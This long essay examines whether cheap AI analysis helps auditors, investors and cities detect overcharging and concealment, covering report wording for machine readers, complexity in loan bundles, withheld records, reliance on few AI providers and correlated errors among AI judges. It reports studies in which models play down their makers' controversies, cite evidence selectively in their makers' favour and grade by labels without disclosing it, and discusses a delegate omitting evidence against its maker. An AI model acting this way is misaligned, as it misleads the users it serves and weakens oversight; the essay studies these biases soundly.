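Padding does more damage when it uses up people's time. Suppose it includes 2,000 odd-looking but innocent payments, and an accountant earning $50 an hour needs half an hour to clear each one. Clearing them all costs $50,000, as much as the original human investigation.

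In recent work on company reports, AI mostly helps the reader. Managers have some freedom in how they divide a business into segments when they report results, which makes it hard to compare companies, or even one company's results from a few years apart. *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) used language models to extract segment results from the annual filings of S&P 500 companies, including details buried in the text and tables. The extracted data made it possible to follow a company's segments as they changed and match them with those of other companies. These were large companies with fairly standard reports, though, and the study didn't test what happens when a company tries to defeat the software.

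*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a model to classify what 9,821 annual reports disclosed about AI. At an hour per report, a person working full time would have needed about five years. The paper also notes a concern that companies can use generative AI to write their reports, which would make long reports cheaper to produce.

One study that seemed to support the optimists is now in doubt. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, had GPT-3.5 summarise a large sample of management reports and calls with investors. The summaries were 25% to 30% as long as the originals, and their tone appeared to explain share price movements better than the tone of the full documents did. Loss-making companies also seemed to pad more, as one would expect if managers were hiding bad news. But the researchers call these findings preliminary and say they are re-evaluating their data, methods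 and conclusions. AI may well be good at finding the important information in padded reports, but this paper is weak evidence of it.

### Wording facts for a machine

Companies have known for years that software reads their reports. According to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), automated downloads of American annual and quarterly filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016.

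Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied how companies responded to software that reads their reports in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*. Much of this software judged a report's tone by counting negative words. For years researchers and investors had relied on a general psychological dictionary from Harvard, but in 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, which became a standard tool.

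Cao and colleagues used the new list to test whether companies were writing for software. They compared companies whose filings had many automated downloads with those whose filings had few. Until 2010 the two groups followed the same trend. After 2011, the companies with many automated downloads used fewer words from the new list, but they didn't make a similar cut in words listed as negative in the Harvard dictionary. If they had just had better news to report, they should have used fewer of both.

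Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use* reports that a Canadian insurance company ran its drafts through IBM's Watson software and replaced words on the list with synonyms that weren't on it. The story is second-hand, from a magazine editor who heard it from the company's executives.

The practice continued after the software improved. In 2018 Google introduced BERT, a language model that accounts for a word's context. Cao and colleagues found that negative tone as measured by BERT then fell more at companies whose investors had more AI expertise. Voice-analysis software also rated managers as sounding more positive and excited on calls with investors if their companies had many automated readers.

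Some of this helps readers, since companies with more automated readers also made their filings easier for software to process, and investors traded on those filings sooner. The study doesn't show that the new wording misled anyone. Companies that needed to raise money avoided the listed words more, while those facing a higher risk of lawsuits avoided them less. So the threat of a sanction seems to restrain this kind of writing even when software doesn't detect it.

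Language models can now rewrite a whole report. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) used them both to score and to improve companies' climate disclosures. When instructed to be accurate, the model made the text clearer or longer, or added unverifiable aspirations unconnected to emissions targets. A company can therefore sound greener without making a false statement.

A reader can guard against persuasive wording by asking for figures. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) used language models to score the reports of 828 American companies on sentiment, commitment, specificity and the ambition of their targets. The companies' numerical targets were only weakly related to their tone, so measuring tone alone would have revealed little about the targets. The same models could measure both. Similarly, the contractor can't easily use wording to influence an audit that compares its invoices with its deliveries.

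Some decisions do depend on arguments, which makes them vulnerable. In Hall's experiment, the AI system that advised him on shareholder votes changed its recommendation after small changes to a proposal's wording. *Building Political Superintelligence* also reports that JPMorgan is building an AI system to vote on behalf of clients with $7 trillion in assets, presumably with people still involved.

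A writer with access to the reader's model can test drafts until one gets the recommendation the writer wants. Suppose one rewording in 20 flips the recommendation. A writer who tests 50 versions then has a 92% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.95^50). The reader can respond by rewording the proposal several times and distrusting any recommendation that changes. This is almost as easy, but the reader learns only that the model's advice is unreliable, so a person then has to study the proposal.

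Human advisers are open to influence too. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) gave an AI model the voting guidelines of ISS, the largest firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. The model's recommendations matched ISS's on 75% of proposals. They differed more often when the company had disclosed using a governance consultant, as one would expect if companies hire consultants partly to win ISS over. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026) found that companies' shares did better when votes went the way its AI system advised, but found no such effect for the advice of Glass Lewis, ISS's main rival. But people presumably wrote most of these proposals for human readers, so neither result shows how AI would handle text written to persuade it.

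Companies now have more reason to write such text. Kekst CNC, a communications consultancy, asked four leading language models how to vote in nearly 50 contested board elections, according to *Proxy Voting* (2026). The models recommended activist investors' candidates in 45% of cases and the company's in 37%, while ISS and Glass Lewis backed the company's in about 55%. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Kekst CNC tells companies that this makes it more important than ever to state their strategy clearly. The consultancy sells such advice, and stating a strategy clearly isn't concealment, but companies could easily go on to test drafts on the models.

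An audit office could test whether AI helps more with hiding overcharges through volume and wording or with finding them. It would hire one team to hide known overcharges in a copy of the city's files and another to find them, giving both the same AI budget and staff time. If the searchers found 60% of the overcharges one year and 80% a year later with newer models, detection would be gaining on concealment. If their share fell, cheaper AI would be helping the contractor more.

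### Complexity that a buyer can't check

A seller might hand over every record in plain language, and the buyer might still be unable to tell whether the seller had cheated. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, showed how this could happen with bundles of loans, if a widely held assumption in computer science is correct.

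The argument relies on operations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but finding the two factors from the product takes much longer. Someone who makes a 1,000-digit number this way knows its factors, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time.

In the model, a bank holds many classes of loans, grouped by traits such as the borrower's region and credit score. Loans in some classes, called "lemons", always default, while loans in the others default half the time. The bank packs the loans into many products to sell, and each product pays out unless too many of its loans default. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but the buyers don't.

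Suppose each product contains 100 loans and pays out unless more than 60 of them default. A product with five lemons has about a 5% chance of paying nothing, and one with 15 lemons has about a 26% chance.

Suppose the bank sells 1,000 of these products, with 5,000 lemons among their 100,000 loans. If it puts five lemons in each product, about 50 products will fail. If it puts 15 lemons in each of 300 products and spreads the other 500 thinly over the rest, about 90 will fail. The bank sells the same loans in both cases, but in the second, buyers who paid for an honest mixture have overpaid.

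The buyers can see which classes went into which product. To catch the bank, they have to find a group of classes that turns up in the same group of products more often than chance would explain. With unlimited computing power, they could test every possible group. With 1,000 classes, 50 of them lemons, there are about 10^85 groups to test. Doubling both numbers raises that to about 10^171, but only roughly doubles the bank's work in packing the products.

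Testing every group is the slowest method, and in an example this crude, a buyer could find the lemons by counting how often each pair of classes appears together. The hardness assumption is that no shortcut works when the bank carefully chooses the size of its portfolio and the number of lemons per product. Computer scientists call this the planted dense subgraph problem. If they draw a dot for each class and each product, and a line whenever a product contains a loan from a class, the rigged products and the lemons form a patch with unusually many lines. No efficient program is assumed to be able to reliably distinguish this drawing from a random one. Cryptographers have proposed an encryption system that depends on the same assumption.

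This is why cheaper computing doesn't remove the bank's advantage. If AI makes computing a thousand times cheaper, the bank can use a larger portfolio, which makes the buyers' search much harder and adds little to the bank's own work. The assumption also covers AI, which is itself a program running on a computer. In the model, rigged bundles can cost the buyers more than all the lemons combined, in which case they would have been better off without the bundling that was supposed to protect them.

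More openness doesn't solve the problem either. Arora and colleagues assume that every buyer can see every transaction, but in some versions of their model, buyers still can't prove that the bank rigged the products, even after the loans have defaulted, because they can't rule out bad luck.

### What limits the result

The assumption is unproven, and somebody, perhaps using AI, could still find a fast method. It is also hard to tell whether any seller has cheated in this way, because a successful fraud would leave no proof. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* mentions the SEC's allegation that Goldman Sachs let an investor who was betting against a product help choose bad mortgages for it. Two banks that bought parts of the product lost almost $1 billion within months. But they hadn't been told how the mortgages were chosen, so the allegation was more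 about withheld information than about an unsolvable puzzle.

Most complicated arrangements are also much easier to check than the theory's worst case. If the contractor splits its price over 300 subcontracts, an AI system with all 300 documents can add up the payments and trace who owns each company. That work takes a person weeks, but it doesn't get exponentially harder as the number of documents grows.

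Buyers and regulators can also change the product. The bank can cheat only because it decides which loans go where. If an outsider assigned them by lottery, the lemons would spread out and do little harm. Arora and colleagues also show that, in their simple setting, it is possible to design products a seller can't rig. Some critics of derivatives would go further and require official approval for each one, as with new drugs. Opponents say this would harm markets and that derivatives help people share risk. A city has an easier choice. It can refuse a contract with 300 linked subcontracts and ask for a fixed price per metre of road, and it loses little by doing so, provided the officials who write the contracts want to be able to check them.

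### Records that nobody hands over

Withheld records are the hardest case for optimists about cheap AI analysis. An AI system can't read a delivery log that the contractor has kept to itself. If the city needs that log to prove its claim against the contractor, making analysis a thousand times cheaper doesn't improve the city's chances.

Cheap analysis may even encourage people to withhold records. When nobody had time to read delivery logs, the contractor risked little by handing them over. If a $500 audit will check every line, the contractor has a reason to withhold the logs or stop keeping them. Forethought concedes that automated investigation would give people more reason to reveal information selectively. A court or regulator may be able to demand the logs, but only if it knows they exist.

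Optimists can answer that secrets leave traces elsewhere. Cao and Chen (2025), in *Corporate Disclosure in the Age of AI*, warn that AI tools can infer a company's strategy and risks from sources it never considered sensitive, such as job advertisements and calls with investors. An auditor could similarly compare the contractor's bill with the amount of asphalt its suppliers say they sold it. But such an inference may justify an investigation without proving anything, and companies can respond by writing vaguer job advertisements.

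Gaps in the records can also be visible. METR's investigators had messages from agents whose transcripts were missing, which is how they discovered that they lacked most of the relevant transcripts. A city could number its invoices and delivery notes so that a missing one stands out, but the numbering has to be in place before anyone has something to hide.

### Letting a machine read confidential records

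Institutions sometimes have good reasons to withhold records, such as protecting patients' privacy or trade secrets. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes letting AI systems examine such records and report what they find without revealing the records.

Under a proposal called structured transparency, a public institution would regularly deposit its internal data in a secure store, run by or for an oversight body. AI systems would compare the data with the institution's public statements and normal procedures, then flag the most serious mismatches for people to review. In the most ambitious version, no person could see the full data, but the public could read summaries as they came out.

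Forethought thinks the hundreds of wrongful prosecutions caused by the British Post Office's Horizon computer system could have been avoided. An AI system that compared the Post Office's assurances about Horizon with the Post Office's own fault reports might have raised the alarm years earlier, provided the Post Office had deposited those reports.

In a related design, confidential monitoring, two parties to a deal would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor would read all of one party's data and ask for anything that seemed to be missing. It would report its conclusions, how adequate its access was, and whether it had noticed attempts to mislead it. The auditor's operator would then delete the data. The contractor could use such an audit to show that it had charged the city the agreed profit margin, without revealing its suppliers' prices to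 competitors.

Both designs remove a respectable excuse for secrecy, but a dishonest institution can still withhold records or deposit false ones. Forethought says AI systems would have to be substantially better to check an institution that manipulates its data, perhaps with its own AI. Faking records is at least riskier than withholding them, because a false delivery log may contradict what the supplier and the bank have on file. Confidentiality can also protect wrongdoers, and Forethought worries that related tools could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup.

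Forethought thinks current models could do the basic comparison fairly reliably. But false accusations could do serious damage, so it suggests giving people a right to reply with further data. Continuous access to an institution's records would probably need new laws, which the institution might resist, so Forethought would start with oversight bodies that already have access. One of its proposed tools would check whether an American federal agency had valid reasons for withholding documents from the public. It would be used by inspectors general, who investigate agencies from the inside and can already read many of these documents. The tool could help soon because it needs no new powers, but it would only cover documents that the agency admits to having.

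Another suggestion is to test such systems on internal documents made public after past scandals, such as the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Researchers could measure how early a system would have detected the fraud and how many honest statements it would have flagged.

Forethought doubts that commercial incentives will be enough to fund these systems, because they may need a large upfront investment while their benefits are widely spread. It wants governments and philanthropists to contribute. The tools for dealing with withheld records are therefore a public good too, and every city has a reason to wait for another to develop them.

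## Dependence on a few AI providers

If each city waits for another to build audit tools, most will probably end up with the same ones, running on models from a handful of companies. A model's audits may then be biased in favor of the company that made it, or that company's customers. The provider may change the model, raise its price or stop supplying it. Audits that seem independent may all contain the same mistakes. Whoever can buy the most computing may also get the best analysis.

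### Whether a delegate would complain about its maker

Hall uses the term "ownership problem" for the model companies' control over AI delegates. *Building Political Superintelligence* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to file a complaint against the company behind its model. The agent might comply, or it might do what the company would prefer. If it refused outright, the user could switch to another model, so the refusal would do little harm. Leaving the strongest evidence out of the complaint would do more harm because the user probably wouldn't notice.

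Several tests come close to Hall's question. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) found that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies. They compared this behavior with the companies' promises. OpenAI's published rules, for example, forbid its assistant to steer users through selective emphasis.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) changed only the company named in a question. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower odds when the company was Anthropic than when it was a rival. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

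Another of their tests is closer to a delegate's work, because the bias affected which evidence the model chose. A user with an interesting job had been offered a better-paid but duller one, and asked for research papers to help them decide. One paper argues that employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful, which is a reason to worry less about taking the duller job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Such advice can be slanted even if every paper cited is real. A delegate drafting a complaint against its maker could leave out the best precedent in the same way.

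Betley and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these results. They developed most of the tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse than its rivals. Many of the biases were also small, and none of the tests involved high stakes.

Hiding names seems to prevent bias in AI graders better than asking them to be fair. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents sets of four answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. On mathematical proofs, a Claude agent picked the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time, when an unbiased grader would pick each 25% of the time. The agents never told the user that the labels had influenced them. On another set of questions, telling the agents to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in the Claude agent but not in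 a GPT agent. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. An audit office could hide contractors' names this way, but it can't hide an AI company's name in a complaint about that company.

An overseer may be able to reduce an AI model's bias towards itself by hiding the model's identity from it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match AI systems' names with good and bad words. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude's about 90% of the time. Through the developer interface, where nothing told it which model it was, the figure was 51%, about chance. When the researchers told it that it was Claude, it favoured Claude almost every time. Matching words is very different from auditing, though the researchers found similar effects when models assessed job candidates and AI products.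 Newer models may also know who made them without being told.

The companies' own rules offer only limited reassurance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave, says that Claude shouldn't privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users. But Anthropic wrote it for its mainline models and acknowledges that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports that Shany reads the document as generally putting Anthropic's interests above those of users. Hall objects that the company behind any such document writes the rules, interprets them and can change them at any time. He wants something closer to a lawyer's duty to a client, backed by technology that would expose a company that broke it.

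### When a supplier withdraws

A decision by OpenAI in August 2026 illustrates a supplier's power. Cursor is a programming tool that offers developers a choice of AI models, including OpenAI's. Shah and Kalia report that SpaceX agreed in June to buy the start-up behind Cursor for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

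OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It accused X, formerly Twitter, of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the social media company. It also said Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. X and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI added that more capable models, such as its forthcoming Astra, made it more accountable for how customers used them. It also said its contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands.

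These may all be good reasons, but xAI also competes with OpenAI. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research company IDC, concludes that the decision turns access to models into a competitive weapon. The effect on developers is limited because they can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts, but Cursor loses its right to future models.

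OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest its contract allowed. That is about half the time regulators needed to investigate the Flash Crash. An audit office that lost its model halfway through such an investigation would have to find a replacement and check that the new model reached the same conclusions about the work already done.

A provider can also influence an auditor without withdrawing access to its model. An audit office that couldn't work without that model would have reason to be tactful about the provider, much as METR was wary of discouraging companies from future investigations.

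Unannounced changes to a model are harder to notice than the model's withdrawal. Suppose the office's model flags 50 contracts as suspicious one year and 30 the next. There may be fewer suspicious contracts, or the provider may have changed the model. The office can find out whether the model has changed by running it every month on the same 100 old contracts, for which it already knows the correct results.

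Price rises are less worrying for now. A tenfold increase would raise the price of a $500 audit to $5,000, still a tenth of what the human investigation cost. But the city is only protected from price rises while it can still find accountants who can do the work by hand.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

A city that doesn't trust one AI model to catch overcharges can use three. Suppose the city is overcharged 1,000 times a year and each model misses 10% of the overcharges. If the models' mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same overcharge 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or once a year on average.

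Now suppose that six of those ten percentage points come from a blind spot that all three models share, such as a type of subcontract that none of them treats as suspicious. All three miss that 6% every time. Each also misses another four points' worth independently, out of the remaining 94%. The share that all three miss is:

0.06 + 0.94 × (0.04/0.94)³ ≈ 0.06

About 60 overcharges now get past the auditors instead of one, although each auditor is as accurate as before. Ten more auditors with the same blind spot wouldn't catch any of the 60.

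A dishonest contractor could make this much worse. If it finds the blind spot, perhaps by testing invoices on the same models, it can put all its overcharges there, and the auditors will miss nearly all of them.

### How alike the models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one dataset, covering 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each, pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average. They would have matched a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

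Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A city that buys the three most accurate models may therefore get three that make similar mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They had to allow for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure starts from this formula:

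Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

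The researchers then had nine models judge written answers from 39 others, without showing them the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

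Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern, which they explain by saying that a model judging answers marks a wrong one as right when it would have made the same mistake. So if the city's agents and its auditor run on the same model, the auditor may miss the overcharge for the same reason the agents did, even if the model has no loyalty to its provider. METR's investigators took this risk when they used an OpenAI model to read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents.

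Newer work estimates how much independent judgement a panel of models contains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. His formula, from survey statistics, is:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

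Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise that above about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Using models from different companies didn't help much either. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors each included models from two different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most alike.

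The items were harder than most audit questions because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. Human judges also make some of the same mistakes as each other. Kohli estimated that ten human judges were equivalent to between four and six independent votes, which is more than the models provided.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for panels. It used 21 combinations of models and instructions as judges to check labels for online shopping, and the panel outperformed each of its members, although the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than rewording the instructions for an old one.

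In auditing, the problems that a panel of AI models overlooks may matter more than the mistakes it makes. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI tended to leave out the same brands when recommending products, but differed in which ones they picked. Two such models auditing contracts might flag quite different ones, and so appear independent, but still miss the same suspicious ones.

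### Hard questions or shared flaws

Some of this overlap may arise because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and that two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Each is wrong on 30% of questions overall, so multiplying their error rates suggests that both will be wrong on 9%. Even if the models have no flaw in common, they will both be wrong on 13%, because both make most of their mistakes on the hard questions.

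In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same kind of data that Kim and Goel had used. When they allowed for difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared and some turned slightly negative. This seriously challenges the earlier findings. One of the three researchers had also worked on Kim's study.

But their method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of a shared flaw counts as hard. Jo and colleagues show that this can hide overlap. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the errors seemed unrelated, and the overlap appeared only after they added other companies' models for comparison. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any amount of overlap.

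Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item, which flaws in the models can't affect. Measured this way, difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall on any of his datasets, and usually much less. The two results are compatible if some questions are hard for language models but easy for people, and those are the questions that should worry a city that has replaced its accountants with AI.

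An overcharge that every auditor misses costs each resident $5 whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on why they missed it. If the case is hard for everybody, the city needs better evidence, such as a sample dug from the road. If the models share a flaw, a person or a very different model might see the problem at once.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that the common objections to using one algorithm for every decision of a certain type, such as hiring or lending, fail, and that the better objections aren't decisive. Their conclusion applies less well to audits, because the main reason to buy a second audit is that it might catch what the first one missed.

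### What a bigger computing budget buys

Kulveit expects companies to have stronger AI representatives than citizens do, partly because they can pay for more computing power. How much the extra money helps depends on how hard the task is. Suppose the city and the contractor are each looking for weaknesses in the other's case. The city spends $500 on ten runs of an AI agent, and the contractor spends $50,000 on 1,000 runs.

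| Chance that one run finds the weakness | City, ten runs | Contractor, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0%, because the model has a blind spot | 0% | 0% |

A hundred times the budget makes the contractor two and a half times as likely to succeed on the easier task and about 63 times as likely on the harder one. So money matters most in complicated disputes, where a contractor with $5 million at stake is also most willing to spend it. As the last row shows, more runs of the same model can't find what that model always misses, so the contractor would have to buy a different model or hire a person.

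An oversight body that can't afford its own computing may have to accept it free from the company it is investigating, as METR did. This isn't true of every public body, since some have more money than the companies they oversee. A national regulator, for example, can easily outspend a small building firm.

Cities could pool their budgets to buy deeper audits. But if they all bought the same audit from the same provider, they would all miss the same problems.

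### Rival, open and public models

Competition between providers is the optimists' simplest answer. An auditor investigating Anthropic, for example, can use a model from Google or OpenAI. This should solve most of the loyalty problem, since Betley and colleagues found that models favoured their own maker, not AI companies in general. Competition also limits price rises and lets auditors keep working if a provider withdraws its service, provided they have already tested a second model. It helps less with shared mistakes, since Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors in Kohli's panel despite coming from rival companies. A rival's model may also be too harsh, so a person should check its accusations.

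Open-weight models are another answer. Their makers publish the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. Nobody can alter or withdraw a copy that an audit office has already downloaded, which removes most of the supplier's power. But these models are behind the best ones, by a matter of months according to a May 2026 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI.

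A lag of months hardly matters for road contracts, because invoices don't get harder to read when a new model comes out. The lag matters more when the system under review runs on the newest model, or when a contractor has used that model to hide something. In the games that Engels and colleagues studied, even a modest gap in ratings lowers the overseer's chances considerably. An overseer rated 100 points below its opponent at a game wins about 36% of the time, and one rated 200 points below wins about 24%. Nobody has shown that a few months' lag puts an auditor that far behind.

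The auditor can also wait, unless the damage is irreversible. If the open model catches up in six months, the auditor can run it on the old records and the city can still reclaim the $5 million, as long as somebody kept the records and the deadline for a claim hasn't passed.

Open-weight models might also add some variety. Removing one of Meta's open Llama models from Kohli's panel reduced the panel's independence more than removing any other judge did. But the errors of two other open models, from DeepSeek and Mistral, were among the most similar to the other judges' errors. Openness alone doesn't make a model's errors different, and someone still has to pay for the computing to run an open model.

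Governments could fund public models, as they fund courts and audit offices. A public model wouldn't have shareholders or paying customers to protect, and a city could use it without fearing a commercial dispute. But the government would control the tool that residents use to check the government. A public model would need an independent board and protected funding, and its makers would have to let outsiders inspect it. If they trained it on much the same text as other models, it might also miss the same problems.

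There is a good argument for spending public money on variety among AI auditors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that each decision-maker can do best by choosing the same scoring system as everyone else, even though a mixture would be better for the group. This resembles the free-rider problem, because each city wants the most accurate auditor and no city wants to pay for a slightly worse one just because it makes different mistakes. A public programme could support the paper's proposal to train accurate models that are less likely to be wrong on the same cases.

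### How to measure independence between auditors

Kohli suggests treating a panel with caution if its effective votes come to less than half the number of judges. By his formula, the three auditors with the shared blind spot are worth about 1.4 votes, just below the threshold of 1.5. But effective votes describe panels that decide by majority, while an audit office may need only one auditor to report a problem.

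A more direct measure is the share of the first auditor's misses that the second auditor catches. If each misses 10% of overcharges independently, the second catches 90% of what the first missed. If each still misses 10%, but 6% of all overcharges fall in a blind spot they share and their other misses are independent, the second catches only 38%.

An audit office could measure this by putting 1,000 known overcharges into a copy of its files and giving the copy to AI auditors from different providers. The first auditor would miss about 100, enough to tell whether a second catches 90% of those or 38%. The office should sort the overcharges by how hard they are for human accountants to detect, so it can separate misses caused by difficult cases from misses caused by flaws that only the models share.

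People should also design the overcharges, or take them from real cases that whistleblowers and engineers uncovered. A model that generated them would probably leave out the kinds models don't detect. Similarly, Kohli avoided a newer benchmark because GPT-4o and Claude had helped decide some of its correct answers.

If the second auditor caught 80% or more of what the first missed, including overcharges that accountants easily spot, rival providers would be an effective check on one another. If it caught less than half, the city would do better to hire an accountant than pay for a second model. The office could also test whether each model favors its own maker. It would give each model the same evidence against its maker and against a rival, and have it write a complaint about each. Lawyers would then judge how strong the complaints are without knowing which model wrote them.

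## Whether citizens can trust audits they cannot check

A lawyer can tell whether an AI-written complaint is strong, and an accountant can judge an AI-written audit, but most residents can't do either, and many still won't know years later whether the work was good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence goods" for services whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. For example, a driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair may never learn that a cheap one would have fixed it.

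*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how a seller can cheat a buyer who cannot judge the service. The seller can do too little, do more than the buyer needs, or charge for work that was never done. An audit firm could have a model skim a city's contracts once, pad the report with trivial findings, or bill for 1,000 runs and perform ten. People who can judge a service seem to receive fewer unnecessary services. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative.

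In their model, competition can keep sellers honest only under certain conditions, one of which is that the buyer can verify what the seller did or the seller is liable for doing too little. This is why people advise drivers to ask the mechanic for the old part. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models customers who can't assess the service before or after they buy it, and finds that some fraud always persists.

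Audits are harder to judge than car repairs in one respect. A driver notices if the car still won't start, but an audit that missed an overcharge looks just like an audit of an honest contract.

Suppose 100 of the city's 1,000 contracts contain an overcharge. A careful audit tool finds 90 of them and clears the other 910 contracts, so a contract it clears has a 1.1% chance of containing an overcharge. A careless tool clears everything, so the chance stays at 10%. A resident who can't tell which tool the city used, and thinks either equally likely, should put the chance for a cleared contract at 5.8%. Cutting the price of the audit from $500 to five cents doesn't change that figure.

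Testing the AI tool would help residents decide whether to trust its audits, but the test is also a public good, and nobody with $5 at stake will pay $20,000 for it. Residents would also need a reason to trust whoever ran the test.

### Relying on people who know more

Optimists can reply that people have never been able to check most of what they rely on. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He concluded that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence herself, as long as she has good reason to think somebody else has it.

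The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubted in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that more audits and more published information would restore trust, because people can't assess much of what they receive. She thought people need to be able to place trust well, which means trusting only those who deserve it.

Residents don't have to understand an audit, but they need a sign of its quality that a bad auditor can't easily fake. A human accountant can lose their licence, clients can sue, and colleagues may notice sloppy work. None of this applies to a model, so the sign has to come from the findings, the audit procedure, or the company that sells the audit. Legally requiring an audit isn't enough, because a poor one may satisfy the requirement.

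### Findings that are easy to check

An AI system might have to read 200,000 pages to discover that a contractor billed $90 a metre for kerbs when the contract price was $60. If it cites the pages that show the two prices, a resident can confirm the difference in five minutes. She doesn't need to know which company's model found it, or whether that model is usually right.

Mathematics has a much stricter version of this. People and AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems. An unreleased model had largely written them. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

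OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its internal audit found these problems.

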